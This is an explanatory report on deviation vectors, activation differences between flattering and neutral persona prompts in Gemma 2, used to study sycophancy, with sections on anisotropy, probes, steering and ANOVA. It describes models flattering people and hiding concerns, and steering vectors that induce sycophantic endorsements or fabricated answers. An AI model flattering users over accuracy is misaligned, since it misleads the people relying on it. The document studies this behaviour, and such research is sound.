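# Deviation vectors: subtracting a neutral baseline to find behaviour-specific directions in transformer activations

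## Activations, directions and the idea of a baseline

A deviation vector is the difference between two internal states of a language model processing the same text. Researchers take the model's state when its instructions call for a certain behaviour, such as flattery, and subtract its state under neutral instructions. They hope that whatever the two states share will cancel, leaving a remainder that is associated with the behaviour rather than the subject of the text. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used deviation vectors to study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to put agreement with people ahead of accuracy.

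In one scenario from Jain and colleagues, a respected physician praises a patient, Sarah, for her dedication to her health, while she has lingering worries about her treatment that she hasn't voiced. They gave this scenario to Gemma 2, an open model from Google, several times, changing only the persona prompt, which is the system instruction that describes what kind of person to act as. The flattering persona was a charming, adaptable character who shifts position when that is socially advantageous. The neutral persona was "thoughtful and balanced" and answered honestly. Under the flattering persona, the model wrote a grateful, enthusiastic reply that gave no hint of the worries. Under the neutral one, it also thanked the doctor, but then raised a few questions about the treatment plan.

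So the two replies differ by roughly a sentence. What differs inside the model, before it has produced the first word of either?

### The vectors inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each. This starting vector is the token's embedding. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector from the current one and adds the two together. The result is a running total of the embedding and every layer's output so far, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For example, if a token's embedding is (2, 1), the first layer adds (1, 0) and the second adds (0, −3), then the residual stream at that token is (3, −2) after two layers.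 Real vectors have hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In this report, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

Attention is the only part of each layer that moves information between tokens, reading from one token's residual stream and writing to another's. In models of this kind, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token of the prompt can draw on the whole text. The model also predicts the reply's first token at that position. Jain and colleagues recorded activations there, at six layers between the 14th and the 34th. Their prompts end in the same words whatever the persona, so the last token's embedding is identical in both runs of the doctor's-office scene. Any difference in its activation must come from the persona prompt, through attention.

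Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two activations match. It is calculated from their dot product and their lengths. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so for (1, 2) and (3, 4) it is 3 + 8 = 11. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 4) has length 5. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0.

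In a space with thousands of dimensions, unlike in a plane, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so their cosine is close to zero. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, put the typical chance cosine at about 0.02 for a small Gemma 2 model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. A cosine of 0.12 in that space is weak, but it is about six times the chance level.

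Research in this area often uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. For the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the first component is the diagonal, which accounts for all the variation. PCA uses no labels, so the directions it finds may not be the ones a researcher cares about.

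A linear probe is trained on labelled activations, for example from flattering and neutral runs. The researcher fits a weight vector and a threshold so that the dot product of the weights and an activation is above the threshold for flattering runs and below it for neutral ones. With weights (0, 1) and threshold 2, the activation (7, 3) counts as flattering and (7, 1) as neutral. If the probe also classifies new activations correctly, this shows that a linear boundary can recover the label, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

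### What "a direction for flattery" would mean

These tools are all linear, so they suit a behaviour only if the activations represent it as something like a direction. The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. It is better treated as an assumption to check than as an established fact. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version looks false, because experiments have found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle and the numbers used in two-digit addition along a spiral. Many examples support the weak version, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. A large share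 of the papers that cite the hypothesis use it to justify linear tools without testing it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

The result of even a fair test can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the experimenters relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The survey advises that any claim about linear representation should specify the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the dataset, because the claim has no definite meaning without them.

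With those blanks filled in, the claim that flattery has a direction becomes fairly concrete. It would be that in Gemma 2, at a given layer and at the last token, switching from the neutral persona to the flattering one moves the activation by roughly the same vector *d* in every situation:

a(situation, flattering) ≈ a(situation, neutral) + *d*

This could easily fail. Flattering a doctor and flattering a manager might move the activation in unrelated ways, in which case the differences would have no common direction.

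### From word arithmetic to contrast pairs

Researchers were subtracting one word vector from another to isolate a meaning before the transformer existed. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the word vectors that a recurrent neural network had learned by predicting text. They noticed that "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars", and that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was very close to "queen". To answer an analogy question, they computed a sum like this and searched the vocabulary for the word with the highest cosine similarity to it. The method got almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies right, where guessing would have got a small fraction of one percent. But Lee and colleagues note that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on earlier analogy tests and under 30% on a larger benchmark.

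In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied the subtraction to the residual stream. Their method, Activation Addition, needs only one pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations for each at a chosen layer, subtracted the second from the first and multiplied the result by a strength coefficient. They then added this vector to the residual stream while the model processed another prompt, which is now called steering. The unmodified model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model completed it with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

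What exactly does "Love" minus "Hate" contain? A bit of algebra helps, and ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supplies it. Suppose each activation is a feature plus a large centre that all activations at that layer share. Then

(love + centre) − (hate + centre) = love − hate

This subtraction removes the centre, but the result mixes "more love" with "less hate", and unless those two are exact opposites it is not a vector for love. Subtracting a baseline instead of an opposite avoids this. The average activation over sports stories might be sports + stories + centre, and the average over stories on mixed themes stories + centre, so the difference would be sports alone. ojorgensen tested this by translating the vectors back into the model's vocabulary. The raw sports average gave "unthinkable", "enormous"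 and "massive", and so did the averages for fantasy and science fiction. After the subtraction, the top words for sports included "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard". ojorgensen describes this evidence as anecdotal, but it shows why one might prefer a baseline to an opposite. Another option is to subtract the overall average, which is called mean-centring.

A single pair of prompts also brings in accidents of wording. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, complained that Activation Addition did not work consistently across behaviours, and replaced the one pair with hundreds. Each pair is a multiple-choice question printed twice, once with the letter of the answer that exhibits the behaviour and once with the letter of its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference at the position of that letter:

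v = (1/N) × Σ [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

Because both prompts in a pair contain the same question, its content should cancel, and averaging over pairs should reduce the noise. However, the activations are measured at the answer letter, which is itself a confounder. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted their activations with PCA, the points always separated by whether the letter was A or B, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. The letter's effect averages out only if A and B are each the answer that matches the behaviour about equally often.

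Adding their sycophancy vector made a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters endorse an all-dessert diet, while subtracting it produced a polite lecture on sugar. The multiple-choice results for sycophancy were much weaker in the 13-billion-parameter model. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added, so even adding the vector slightly lowered the probability. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, the corresponding figures were 0.57, 0.45 and 0.83. The method has nonetheless remained in use. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) treats using a single pair and averaging over pairs as two cases of one formula. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) still extracts its directions by averaging, and uses random vectors of equal length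 as a control.

### The deviation vector

Jain and colleagues keep the pairing but change what differs within a pair. The text of the situation stays fixed, the persona prompt varies, and the thing they subtract is a neutral condition instead of an opposite one. Write a(i, k) for the activation that the model reaches on situation i under mode k, where a mode is a hypothesised kind of behaviour such as ingratiating flattery. The deviation vector is

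δ(i, k) = a(i, k) − a(i, baseline)

The second term is the matched baseline: same situation, same layer, same token position, neutral persona.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activations for the doctor's-office scene are (90, 40, 6) under the flattering persona and (90, 40, 1) under the neutral one. Their cosine similarity is 0.999, which on its own would suggest that the persona had almost no effect. The real figure in the sycophancy study is about 0.99. Subtracting the neutral activations from the flattering ones gives the deviation vector (0, 0, 5). In a second situation, a meeting with a manager, the activations are (90, −20, 7) under the flattering persona and (90, −20, 1) under the neutral one. The deviation vector is (0, 0, 6), which points in exactly the same direction as the first, although the two situations differ a lot in their second entry. The numbers were chosen so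 that the situation cancels exactly. A real network may not keep situation and persona in separate entries or combine them by addition.

If every situation appears in both conditions, the average of the deviation vectors for one mode equals the difference in means, which is the average activation under the mode minus the average under the baseline. The method adds to its predecessors by keeping the individual difference for each situation. For example, if two situations deviate by (5, 0) and (−5, 0), the difference in means is zero, but the separate vectors show two large shifts in opposite directions. The sycophancy study has 948 situations and three modes, which give 2,844 deviation vectors at each layer. It can apply PCA to these vectors to find the deviation subspace, the few directions that account for most of a mode's shift.

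The persona prompt for the neutral condition includes instructions to be honest and to keep a view one believes is correct. The deviation vector for flattery is therefore flattery minus mild candour, and in that respect it is closer to "Love" minus "Hate" than the word "neutral" suggests.

### Describing, detecting, changing

Researchers use vectors of this kind for description, detection and intervention, and these uses are easy to confuse. Description means measuring the angles between the deviation vectors of different modes, or checking whether the vectors form clusters. Detection means applying a probe to a new activation to identify which behaviour is under way. Intervention means adding the vector to a run (steering) or removing it from one (ablation) to see whether the output changes.

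Park and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues survey, considered pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They proved that three claims are equivalent under a suitably modified dot product: the differences lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. But the proof covers only the final layer, just before the model turns its vector into a prediction. Deviation vectors usually come from earlier layers, where the link between the three claims is an open empirical question.

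In at least one case, a direction that detected a difference between prompts did not steer the model as expected. Galeone and colleagues asked a small Gemma 2 model about places and things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", alongside matched questions about real ones. From the fifth layer on, both a linear probe and a difference-in-means direction separated the invented from the real without error. But when they added the difference-in-means direction to the residual stream during generation, the model refused less often and made up more answers. For output format, a single vector read off the model's output weights both distinguished code-fenced from clean answers and, when added, removed the fences every time. A direction they built by subtracting activations for the same format contrast was almost at right angles to that vector. They also found that the angle between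 a detecting direction and a controlling one did not predict which behaviours could be steered.

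## Why activations recorded under different behaviours look nearly identical

Jain and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between raw activations was about 0.99 when they changed the persona but kept the situation, and nearly the same when they changed the situation but kept the persona. They concluded that the situation accounts for most of the variance in the activations, and that the effect of the mode is "a small perturbation on top".

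Jain and colleagues gave a similar explanation for a second set of figures. For each of three sycophantic modes (warm accommodation, flattery and conflict avoidance), they averaged the layer 18 activations over all the situations. The cosine distance between these averages, which is one minus the cosine similarity, was 0.0070 for warmth and flattery, 0.0036 for warmth and conflict avoidance, and 0.0102 for flattery and conflict avoidance. They call these distances misleadingly small and attribute this to shared situational content.

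The distances are misleading, but a shared scene doesn't explain the two cosines. Replacing one of the two doctor's office scenes with a manager's meeting hardly made the activations less alike, so most of their similarity must come from something the two settings have in common.

### What reaches the last token

Three things could make activations at the last token resemble each other: the content of the situation, the fixed wording of the prompts, and a common vector that the model produces for almost any text.

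Attention carries the content of the situation to the last token. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a vector from every earlier token and takes a weighted average of these vectors. The words about the physician and his praise therefore contribute to the last token's activation under every persona. Their contribution is not exactly the same for each persona, because the situation comes after the persona's description in the prompt and the activations of its tokens already depend on that description.

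Every prompt in the sycophancy study opens with the same preamble, an instruction to play a specific person and stay in character. The persona and the situation come next, followed by a fixed instruction to react as that person would and to reply once. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the preamble's activations are the same in every run. The final instruction comes after the persona and the situation, so its activations differ somewhat between runs.

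In a control experiment, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 new scenarios that induced each mode through social pressure alone, without a persona prompt. The activations were offset from the earlier ones by a large constant vector, which they treat as the same for all three modes. A probe trained on the persona prompts classified only 35% of the new cases correctly at layer 18, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 58% when they standardised each set of activations separately. So part of what the original activations share seems to come from the persona format, although the new scenarios may also account for some of the offset.

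The last token is always the same, but its activations can still carry information about the context. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted how often a layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this happened about 12.4 times per newline token and 7.6 times per occurrence of "sustainability". Punctuation and the word "assistant", which appears in chat templates, also had high counts. They tentatively suggest that these tokens need more context to interpret, and that models may collect information at closing punctuation. If so, the end of a template is a good place to look for the combined effect of persona and situation.

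The common vector has an advantage over the other two, which a little arithmetic shows. The weights in an attention head add up to one. Suppose that each earlier token has the vector *c* + *e*, where *c* is common to all tokens and *e* is specific to that token. The weighted average is then

*c* + (weighted average of the *e*'s)

When an attention head averages vectors from several tokens, the component they share keeps its full strength. The parts specific to each token point in different directions and partly cancel, especially when the head spreads its attention over many tokens. Real heads also rescale and transform the vectors, so this account is simplified, but it suggests why a common component would persist from layer to layer.

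### Anisotropy and the dimensions that dominate cosine

Transformer activations are usually anisotropic, meaning they lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated ones have a high cosine similarity. In an isotropic space, vectors would point equally in all directions and random pairs would have a cosine similarity near zero. In 2019 Ethayarajh proposed measuring anisotropy by the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, and found that any two words in the final layer of GPT-2 were almost perfectly similar.

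Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which entries of the vectors were responsible. Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions,

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

so they could calculate how much each dimension contributes. They did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in each of four transformers with 768 dimensions. In the eleventh layer of a model called XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single dimension supplied 99.6% of it. All four models had a few such "rogue dimensions". Two older sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe, had average cosines of only 0.10 to 0.13, and no dimension dominated them.

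One large entry is enough to produce the figure in the sycophancy study. The study's model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, has 3,584 dimensions. If 3,583 of them hold unrelated numbers of typical size 1 and the last always holds 600, each activation's squared length is about 360,000 + 3,583. The cosine between two activations with nothing else in common is then about 360,000/363,583, or 0.99.

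A large entry that stays constant pushes every cosine towards 1, but the small differences between cosines still reflect the other dimensions. A large entry that varies is a bigger problem because it also dominates those differences. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the top dimension and recomputing the similarities. In XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained less than 3% of the variance in the old ones, so that one dimension had largely determined which tokens appeared similar. For deviation vectors, subtraction removes a constant entry but not one that changes between the two runs.

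Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine did not have a correspondingly large effect. Standardising each dimension, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity.

There is also evidence that the common vector has little to do with any particular task. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) tested mean-centring on vectors meant to make GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, perform tasks such as naming a country's capital. Steering at the fifteenth layer with the average activation over examples of a task gave 29.2% accuracy across six tasks, and mean-centring raised this to 45.7%. But the gain didn't appear at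 every layer, and the degree of anisotropy didn't predict where it would.

One explanation for the common vector in transformer activations is that training keeps pushing the representations of rare words in the same direction, and the others drift along with them. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that read characters or bytes, which have no rare words in their vocabulary. Those models were also anisotropic, meaning that their representations pointed in similar directions, and some were more so than ordinary models. Transformers trained on speech were anisotropic too. They then added an artificial common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer and found that its attention concentrated on fewer tokens. They suggest that training favours this sharper attention and that the drift is a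 by-product. "Inherent" is still too strong, because their own measurements include an image transformer that was close to isotropic.

### Newer models

Measurements from 2026 show that a cosine of 0.99 between unrelated texts is quite ordinary. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran about a thousand sentences, each in ten languages, through 21 models. For each layer they took 5,000 random pairs of activations and averaged the cosines. They also counted how many principal components it takes to cover 98% of the variance. Six of the models came out as follows:

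| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but in one model the variance is spread over thousands of directions and in the other it is almost all in two. A researcher can therefore learn almost nothing from a high cosine about how the activations vary.

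Some other models are much less anisotropic. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found average cosines of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, against 0.8 in a Pythia model. The cosine also depends on which vectors are compared. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that carries its memory in a running state instead of using attention. For ten sentences on topics such as cats, pizza and quantum mechanics, the average cosine was 0.9999 between final states but 0.45 between the model's outputs averaged over each sentence. Because these figures vary so much, a figure from another model can't be assumed to hold for Gemma 2.

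Much of the recent work concerns an extreme case called massive activations, where a few tokens have entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer in each model, where the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, increases the values several hundredfold. The residual stream then carries them to later layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested the effect of removing the connections that form the residual stream. Massive activations still appeared in early layers but largely stopped spreading. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single entry in the feed-forward network's input, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether a token develops them.

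Massive activations probably don't directly explain the 0.99 in the sycophancy study, because they tend to occur on the first token and Jain and colleagues recorded the last. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes the standard pattern as an outlier on the first token, always in the same dimension. In its experiments, small models rebuilt that outlier even when they had a separate channel for their answers. A very large entry on the last token would have to be of the more widespread kind that Timkey and van Schijndel found.

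Models differ greatly in how large their activations get. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components cover 50 to 90% of the variance there, while models whose values grow gradually need hundreds of components.

### Does the situation dominate?

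Cosine similarity depends on everything in an activation, including the parts that never change. Variance depends only on departures from the average. The inference that Jain and colleagues drew runs the two together, and an invented example shows how they come apart. Let the first entry of each activation be common to all inputs, the second depend on the situation and the third on the persona:

- doctor's office, flattering: (100, 7, 7)
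- doctor's office, neutral: (100, 7, −7)
- manager's meeting, flattering: (100, −7, 7)

Changing either the persona or the situation gives a cosine of 10,000/10,098, or 0.99, so the two matter equally. The first entry produces nearly all of the similarity and none of the variance. In the doctor and manager example that introduced the deviation vector, the situation entries were 40 and −20. Changing the persona there left the cosine at 0.999, but changing the situation lowered it to 0.80, as we would expect if the situation dominated.

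The two published cosines, both about 0.99, limit how much the effects of situation and persona can differ, but they don't show which is larger. For two vectors of length L, the squared distance is 2L²(1 − cos), which is 0.02L² when the cosine is 0.99. If "about 0.99" covers anything from 0.985 to 0.995, the squared distance lies between 0.01L² and 0.03L². Changing the situation could therefore have anywhere from a third to three times the squared effect of changing the persona. The situation may well account for most of the variance in Gemma 2, but these cosines aren't evidence that it does.

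Averaging the activations at layer 18 doesn't make the behaviours easier to tell apart either. Each average covers the same 948 situations, so the details of any one scene mostly average out. This leaves all three averages with the common vector, the effect of the prompt format and whatever is typical of scenes about social pressure.

Only a decomposition of the variance can show why the activations look so similar. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) decomposed the variance for words that belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They first divided each dimension by its standard deviation so that a few rogue dimensions would not dominate the result. They then split the average activation for each use into an overall mean, a part for the word, a part for the class and a remainder for the particular pairing. In six language models,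 the word accounted for 19 to 38% of the variance between tokens, the class for 1 to 3% and the pairing for 2 to 8%. The rest was specific to the context. The same calculation would work for the sycophancy study, which has every situation under every condition, with situations in place of words and personas in place of classes.

### What a small distance hides

A cosine distance of 0.0102 looks negligible, but cosine is a poor guide to size when two vectors are nearly parallel. Taking the square root of the formula above, two vectors of length L at cosine distance d differ by a vector of length

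L × √(2d)

If the average activations for flattery and conflict avoidance are equally long, they differ by about 14% of their length (√0.0204 ≈ 0.143), and the angle between them is about 8 degrees. The distances of 0.0070 and 0.0036 correspond to differences of 12% and 8%. When the common vector makes up nearly all of the length, a 14% difference can be a large part of the total variation.

The square root also means that similar cosines can correspond to very different distances between activations. At the cosine of 0.9999 that *Lost in State Space* reports for Mamba, the difference between two activations is only 1.4% of their length, compared with 14% at 0.99.

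Whether a probe can separate two classes depends on how far apart they are compared with the spread within each class. Suppose that in the invented example the persona entry stays between 6 and 8 for flattering runs and between −8 and −6 for neutral ones. A threshold at zero then classifies every run correctly, even though the cosine between the class averages is 0.99. Raising the common entry from 100 to 1,000 would increase the cosine to 0.9999, but the threshold would still classify every run correctly. If the persona entry instead varied by 20 in either direction around its average in each class, the classes would overlap heavily, even though their averages and the cosine between them would be unchanged.

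Real models also retain distinguishing information after some components of their activations are removed. When Holmström and colleagues removed the two largest principal components from Qwen3-8B's activations, probes could still identify a sentence's language, because most of that information was in the low-variance remainder. Houghton and colleagues removed both the part for the word and the direction shared by all members of a class. A classifier could still distinguish noun uses from verb uses of the same word with 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model they tested (chance was 50%).

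In the sycophancy study, linear probes identified the persona condition perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Jain and colleagues also measured the distances between the modes in units of the spread within each mode (the Mahalanobis distance). At layer 18 these distances were between 51 and 69, and they regard anything above 3 or 4 as well separated. The exact values should be treated with some caution because they depend on how the spread is estimated. The three modes supply 2,844 activations, which is too few to estimate the spread in all 3,584 dimensions without some simplification.

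The same shortage of data affects the probes. With 3,032 training activations in 3,584 dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always fit even a random labelling, so perfect accuracy on the training data would not show that the behaviours are separable. The evidence for separability is the probes' perfect accuracy on 756 activations from 189 situations not used in training.

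## What subtracting a matched baseline cancels and what it leaves

Linear probes can read the persona from Gemma 2's activations despite the large common vector, so the activations do contain information about behaviour. Subtracting a matched baseline is an attempt to isolate that information. Jain and colleagues state that the subtraction cancels the shared situational component "exactly" and leaves only the shift specific to the mode. That would be true if the model represented a situation the same way under every persona and then added something for the persona, but a transformer's design doesn't guarantee this.

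### Splitting an activation into four parts

Picture a table with one row for each situation, one column for each condition and an activation in every cell. Each activation splits into four parts:

a(i, k) = m + s(i) + c(k) + g(i, k)

Here m is the average of all the activations in the table. It contains the common vector and anything else typical of the prompts in the dataset. The situation effect s(i) is the average of row i minus m, and the condition effect c(k) is the average of column k minus m. The interaction g(i, k) is the remainder, which depends on the pairing of situation i with condition k.

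Statisticians call this decomposition a two-way analysis of variance, or ANOVA, which *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) credits to Fisher in 1925. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a three-factor version to language models and stresses that it is an exact identity. It holds for any set of activations because the last term absorbs whatever the others miss. The parts are also at right angles to each other on average over the table, so their average squared lengths add up to the total variance and each part has a definite share of it.

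Now subtract the baseline b from mode k for the same situation:

a(i, k) = m + s(i) + c(k) + g(i, k)

a(i, b) = m + s(i) + c(b) + g(i, b)

δ(i, k) = [c(k) − c(b)] + [g(i, k) − g(i, b)]

Subtracting a matched baseline cancels the common vector and the situation effect, however large they are. It leaves the difference between the condition effects, which includes whatever character the baseline persona has. It also leaves the difference between the interactions, which still depends on the situation.

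Suppose two situations have baseline activations of (10, 2, 0) and (10, −2, 0). The first entry is common to all activations, and the second differs between the situations. Under the mode, the activations are (10, 2, 1) and (10, −2, 1), so both deviation vectors are (0, 0, 1). The mode and the situation don't interact in this example, and the subtraction does everything Jain and colleagues say it does.

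If one number changes, so that the mode activation in the second situation is (10, −1.2, 1), the deviation vectors become (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.8, 1), and the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.78. Their average is (0, 0.4, 1), so the mean direction now includes the entry that distinguishes the two situations, which the subtraction was supposed to remove.

The interaction responsible for this accounts for only 1% of the variance in the altered table, compared with 91% for the situation effect and 8% for the condition effect. But subtracting the baseline removes the situation effect, and the interaction then makes up 12% of the average squared length of the deviation vectors. A researcher who wants to know whether deviation vectors are clean should therefore compare the interaction with the condition effect, because the usual measure, its share of the total variance, will almost always look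 reassuringly small.

By construction, the interactions in each column average to zero, so the mean deviation vector is always c(k) − c(b). It still depends on which situations are used, because c(k) is itself an average over them. With three situations of the first type for every one of the second, the mean direction in the altered example would be (0, 0.2, 1) instead of (0, 0.4, 1). When there are interactions, a direction for flattery is therefore specific to the collection of situations used to compute it.

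"Exactly" is therefore correct only for the additive part of the activation. The individual deviation vector doesn't depend on additivity, since it is the change that switching persona made to the activation in that situation. A researcher assumes additivity when treating that vector as a property of the mode, which should look the same in any other scene.

Brain imaging faced the same problem in the 1990s. In cognitive subtraction, researchers scan people doing a task and then a control task that lacks one mental component, and attribute the difference between the scans to that component. In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), Friston and colleagues criticised an assumption behind many such studies called pure insertion, which is that a component can be added to a task without changing how the brain carries out the rest. In ANOVA terms, the interaction is assumed to be zero.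 They argued that this assumption doesn't hold for the way neurons implement cognitive processes. The field has since made more use of factorial designs, which vary two things independently and estimate the interaction instead of assuming it is zero.

### How a transformer creates interactions

Attention mixes situation and persona by multiplication, because the weights that a head gives to earlier tokens depend on what the current token already holds. Suppose that in the doctor's-office scene a head reads two words, one of praise with vector *p* and one of worry with vector *w*. Under the neutral persona it weights them equally and produces 0.5*p* + 0.5*w*. Under the flattering persona it produces 0.8*p* + 0.2*w*. The difference is

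0.3(*p* − *w*)

This vector consists entirely of the scene's own content, and the persona has only changed the proportions. The same shift of attention in the manager's meeting would give a different vector because the words are different. If words of praise share a component across scenes, it will remain after averaging over situations, and the mean direction will be something like "praise rather than worry".

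Normalisation can also make the persona's effect depend on the situation. Before each attention or feed-forward block, the model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size. Say the situation contributes (3, 0) in one scene and (−3, 0) in another, and the persona adds (0, 4) in both, so the contributions are additive before rescaling. After rescaling to length 1, adding the persona moves the first scene from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and the second from (−1, 0) to (−0.6, 0.8). The persona's effect is now (−0.4, 0.8) in the first scene and (0.4, 0.8) in the second, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. The effects differ because the total length is fixed, so adding the persona entry shrinks the situation entry, which has opposite signs in the two scenes.

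The common vector that made the raw cosines uninformative helps here. If every activation in this example had an extra entry of 100, all the lengths would lie between 100.0 and 100.2, so rescaling would divide every activation by nearly the same number and create almost no interaction.

Feed-forward networks can produce an interaction from two additive inputs because their neurons respond nonlinearly. Suppose a simple neuron outputs max(0, x), where x is the sum of +1 if the scene involves an authority figure, +1 if the persona is flattering, and a constant −1. The neuron outputs 1 when both conditions hold and 0 in the other three cases. The interaction accounts for a third of the variance in that output.

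Houghton and colleagues tested whether networks represent an interaction even when the data doesn't require one. They trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled how much the next word depended on an item, on its class and on the particular pairing. In some of the languages, the next word didn't depend on the pairing. Networks with max(0, x) neurons still represented an interaction in 45% of the runs on those languages, by a test that should give false positives 5% of the time. The interaction was small, with a median size of 0.6% of the item-and-class structure in the widest networks. Without the nonlinearity, a network of any width can't represent an interaction, because a linear function of additive inputs is additive.

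So some interaction is to be expected in any transformer, even if flattery works the same way in every scene.

### What pairing changes

In a balanced design, where each of n situations occurs once in each condition, it takes one line to prove that the mean deviation vector equals the difference in means:

(1/n) Σ [a(i, k) − a(i, b)] = (1/n) Σ a(i, k) − (1/n) Σ a(i, b)

Summing the differences between paired activations gives the same vector as summing each side of the pairs first and then subtracting. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out that this also holds for the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues compute from multiple-choice questions.

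It follows that the pairing has no effect on the average direction. The right-hand side doesn't record which baseline went with which mode activation, so one could shuffle the baselines at random and get the same mean. In the original example without interaction, swapping the two baselines gives

- (10, 2, 1) − (10, −2, 0) = (0, 4, 1)
- (10, −2, 1) − (10, 2, 0) = (0, −4, 1)

The mean is (0, 0, 1), as before. But the cosine between the two differences has gone from 1 to −0.88, and they vary only along the second entry. PCA on the mismatched differences would return the axis that separates the situations. With the correct pairs, the two differences are identical and the only direction they contain is the mode's. A study that uses nothing except the average could therefore skip the pairing, while a study of the deviation subspace, of clusters or of per-situation cosines depends on it completely.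 (Comparing two modes raises a further difficulty, since both subtract the same baseline activation.)

The average depends on having the same situations in both conditions. If the baseline run for the second situation were missing, the difference in means would be (10, 0, 1) − (10, 2, 0) = (0, −2, 1). The largest component, −2, would come from the mismatch in situations.

The spread that pairing reveals is also a measure of the interaction. For one mode with mean deviation *d*, the fraction

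1 − |*d*|² / (average of |δ|²)

is the share of the deviation vectors' squared length that varies from one situation to the next. It is 0 when all the deviations are identical. In the altered example it is 1 − 1.16/1.32, or 12%. Anyone with the deviation vectors can calculate it in a moment, and it says more about additivity than a plot of the first two principal components.

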